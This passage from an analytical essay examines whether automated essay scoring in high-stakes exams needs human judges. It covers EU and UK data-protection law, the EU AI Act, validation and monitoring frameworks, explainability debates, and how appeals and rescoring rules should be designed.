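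The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, so exam bodies have more than a year to prepare.

### Data-protection rights

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a university place or visa would normally be significant enough. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An exam body might therefore be able to use machine-only scoring, but it would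 have to offer applicants human intervention afterwards. It might struggle to show that automated scoring was necessary for the contract, since other tests manage with human examiners.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no real influence on the decision. In 2018 guidelines, European data-protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees the engine's score of 2 and a confidence value but can't open the essay would fail that test. A reviewer who has to approve 300 essays an hour would probably fail it too. A random read-behind doesn't help an applicant whose essay isn't sampled, because a person has to be involved in the decision about her.

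An exam body may be making an automated decision even if it only supplies a score and a university decides whom to admit. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to grant a contract. The same reasoning seems to apply to exam scores when a university automatically rejects everyone below a 4, although the court was not considering exams.

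The UK loosened its own version of the law in 2025. Organisations there can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Data-protection law in England could therefore allow machine-only scoring that Ofqual forbids. In Texas, where neither law applies, a family that wants a person to reconsider a score depends mainly on the state's rescoring scheme.

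### Why the judge might have to be a person

The first argument for human judgement is that examiners can assess unexpected answers. Suppose a history student argues that a famous revolution never happened as a single event, and that later writers invented the idea. Even if the mark scheme doesn't mention this argument, an examiner can follow it, check it against the facts and decide how well it meets the criteria. Bennett and Zhang write that an engine "cannot, in any real sense, understand and react to" what a student writes. Examiners take shortcuts too, but when a shortcut fails they can go back to the meaning of the sentences.

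Williamson distinguishes judgement, which involves deliberation, from reckoning, which is a kind of calculation. She also draws on Baird and Black, who argue that examiners in school subjects score according to values they have absorbed from their discipline and from teaching. If they are right, an essay's correct score, unlike its word count, doesn't exist until someone judges the essay. A community of examiners settles what counts as good history partly by scoring history essays, and an engine that predicts their scores takes no part in that.

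Students may also be entitled to an expert's judgement, whether or not it is more accurate than an automated score. In *Ofqual boss*, Bauckham (2026) describes an implied social contract in which students take standardised tests on the promise that the results will have real value. Students currently expect trained examiners to read their work.

The claim about understanding is partly testable. If understanding affects the scores, engines should do worse than examiners on good answers that nobody anticipated. An exam body could collect a few hundred such answers, have a panel of senior examiners agree on their scores, and check whether the engine or ordinary examiners came closer to them. Philosophers still dispute whether modelling meaning accurately amounts to understanding it, but the exam body could learn whether the scores were good enough without settling that. The argument is much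 weaker for one-word answers, which leave little to judge once the mark scheme exists.

The entitlement argument would hold even if the engine did well on that test. But anyone who relies on this argument has to insist that experts read the essays. A student who was promised an expert's judgement has not received it if the expert approved a score without reading the essay.

### Why validation and monitoring might be enough

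Burstein and LaFlair (2024), who both worked at Duolingo, set out a different approach in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*. They consider human oversight essential in high-stakes tests that use AI, but they spread it across the whole test. Under their framework, people review questions that AI has written, evaluation studies establish that automated scores are accurate, and human proctors verify the software's decisions about cheating. A person therefore decides each case of suspected cheating, while an ordinary test-taker's score rests on statistical evidence. This makes sense if an accusation of cheating is worse than a low score, though an applicant can lose a university place over either.

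One recommended risk-management framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An exam body following it would make particular people accountable for the scoring engine (govern), record the benefits and risks of its intended use (map), test how well it works (measure), and plan how to handle problems (manage). The framework emphasizes monitoring and accountability, and none of its four functions requires a person to judge each essay.

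There is a strong practical argument for this approach. Reviewers miss errors and sometimes change correct scores to wrong ones. An exam body might improve results more by spending its money on blind scoring of a random sample and better tests of the engine than on a quick human look at every essay. An engine's faults are also easier to correct than those of thousands of examiners. The argument is strongest for English tests, which measure the same skills in similar people year after year. Williamson agrees that validation studies are a far better investment for these tests than for school exams with new questions each session.

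Defenders of AI scoring also object to comparing it with an ideal examiner. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, points out that double marking and standardisation exist because people are inconsistent. It argues that regulators should ask whether AI makes the whole process more accurate and fair, which is a reasonable test. Its main example is less persuasive because it doesn't specify the type of response being scored. In an unnamed project, AI scores agreed with moderated benchmark scores more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses, which would be remarkable for essays but unimpressive for one-word answers. The project also sent responses to people when the AI had low confidence in its scores, so it supports this division of work rather than machine-only scoring.

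Burstein and LaFlair's case still depends on studies of each test, and their framework describes the evidence a company should gather but doesn't provide it. The company that sells the test usually gathers this evidence itself. Monitoring would be much more credible if an outside body had the power to stop the automated scoring. But even excellent monitoring can't establish whether one applicant's score of 2 is right, so an exam's fairness depends more on appeals when people score fewer of its essays.

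### Whether machines face a double standard

People often insist that a person make the final decision because nobody can explain an engine's score. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, because human minds are nearly as opaque as neural networks. An examiner who gives an essay a 2 may sincerely believe she did so because the evidence was weak, when the real reason was that untidy handwriting had put her in a bad mood. If society accepts her score without access to her neurons, Zerilli and colleagues would ask why it should demand a full account of an engine's parameters.

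Jocelyn Maclure replies that this argument treats decisions as if each were made in one person's mind alone. A judge may be biased or tired, but judicial institutions make reasoning a social process, designed to neutralise individual judges' limitations as far as possible. Williamson sees a parallel in the training and monitoring of examiners.

Another philosopher, Adams, questions whether an explanation has to come from the decision-maker. People who know the norms of a profession can often work out why one of its members made a decision. A teacher who knows how examiners apply a mark scheme can usually see why an essay got a 2, even if the examiner leaves no comments. Adams argues that this makes human decisions easier to understand than a machine's, because there are no comparable norms for explaining what a machine does.

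Maclure's reply defeats the claim that machines may be opaque because people are, but it doesn't show that the judge must be human. An exam body can also build institutional checks around an engine, such as seeded answers, samples scored blind by humans, and appeals. Human examiners can have few such checks themselves, since most scripts in England have a single reader. Staff can also test an engine more thoroughly than any examiner, by having it rescore a thousand edited copies of an essay. A fair standard would require the whole process to find and correct errors equally well, whether a person or an engine gives the first score. To meet it, engines would need different checks from people, and probably more of them, because an engine repeats its mistakes.

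### What an appeal needs

The applicant who received a 2 first needs to know why, so she can decide whether to appeal. She should be able to find out whether a person read her essay, what she scored on each criterion and how the rubric describes a 2. If she asks for more, a rater can read the essay and write down why it does or doesn't fit that description. She could rely on the rater's explanation more than on one generated by the engine. From December 2027, Article 86 of the EU AI Act will entitle some people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements.

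A candidate who challenges an engine's essay score also needs a fresh human score. Some errors have an obvious correction. *Interpretation and Definitions (Condition TQ23)*, part of Ofqual's rules for technical qualifications, defines an administrative error as a failure to score a task or to add up the total correctly. The right score for an essay is less obvious. When exam boards in England review GCSE and A-level scripts, the reviewer can change a score only if it could not reasonably have been given, not just because they would have given a different one. Deferring to another examiner's academic judgement in this way is sensible, but an engine's score doesn't reflect anyone's academic judgement of the essay. If no person has read the essay, a new rater should score it without seeing the engine's score.

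The exam body then needs a rule for what to do with the new score. Suppose raters score an essay correctly half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time, and appeals can only raise a score.

| | Engine was right | Engine was one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises if one new rater gives more than the engine | 25% | 75% |
| Score rises only if two new raters both give more | 6% | 56% |

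With one rater, a quarter of the students whose scores were already right would gain a point by chance. Adding a second rater would prevent most of these gains, but nearly half of the students who had been scored too low would get no increase. Replacing the engine's score with the average of two new scores, even when that average is lower, would be more accurate than either rule, but the risk of losing points would discourage some students with good cases from appealing. An exam body has to choose between these errors and should publish its choice before anyone appeals.

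Finally, the exam body needs a rule for students who never appealed, since an engine that mis-scored one essay has probably mis-scored similar ones. Suppose two new raters both give the applicant a 4, and staff suspect that the engine penalised her for quoting the reading passage at length. They search the archive and find 400 other essays with as much quotation, and raters score 50 of them blind. If raters normally give at least 2 points more than the engine on one essay in 50, but do so on 20 of these, the exam body has found a fault and should have people score the other 350. About 140 of those students, most of them unaware of any problem, are likely to find that they should have received at least 2 more points.
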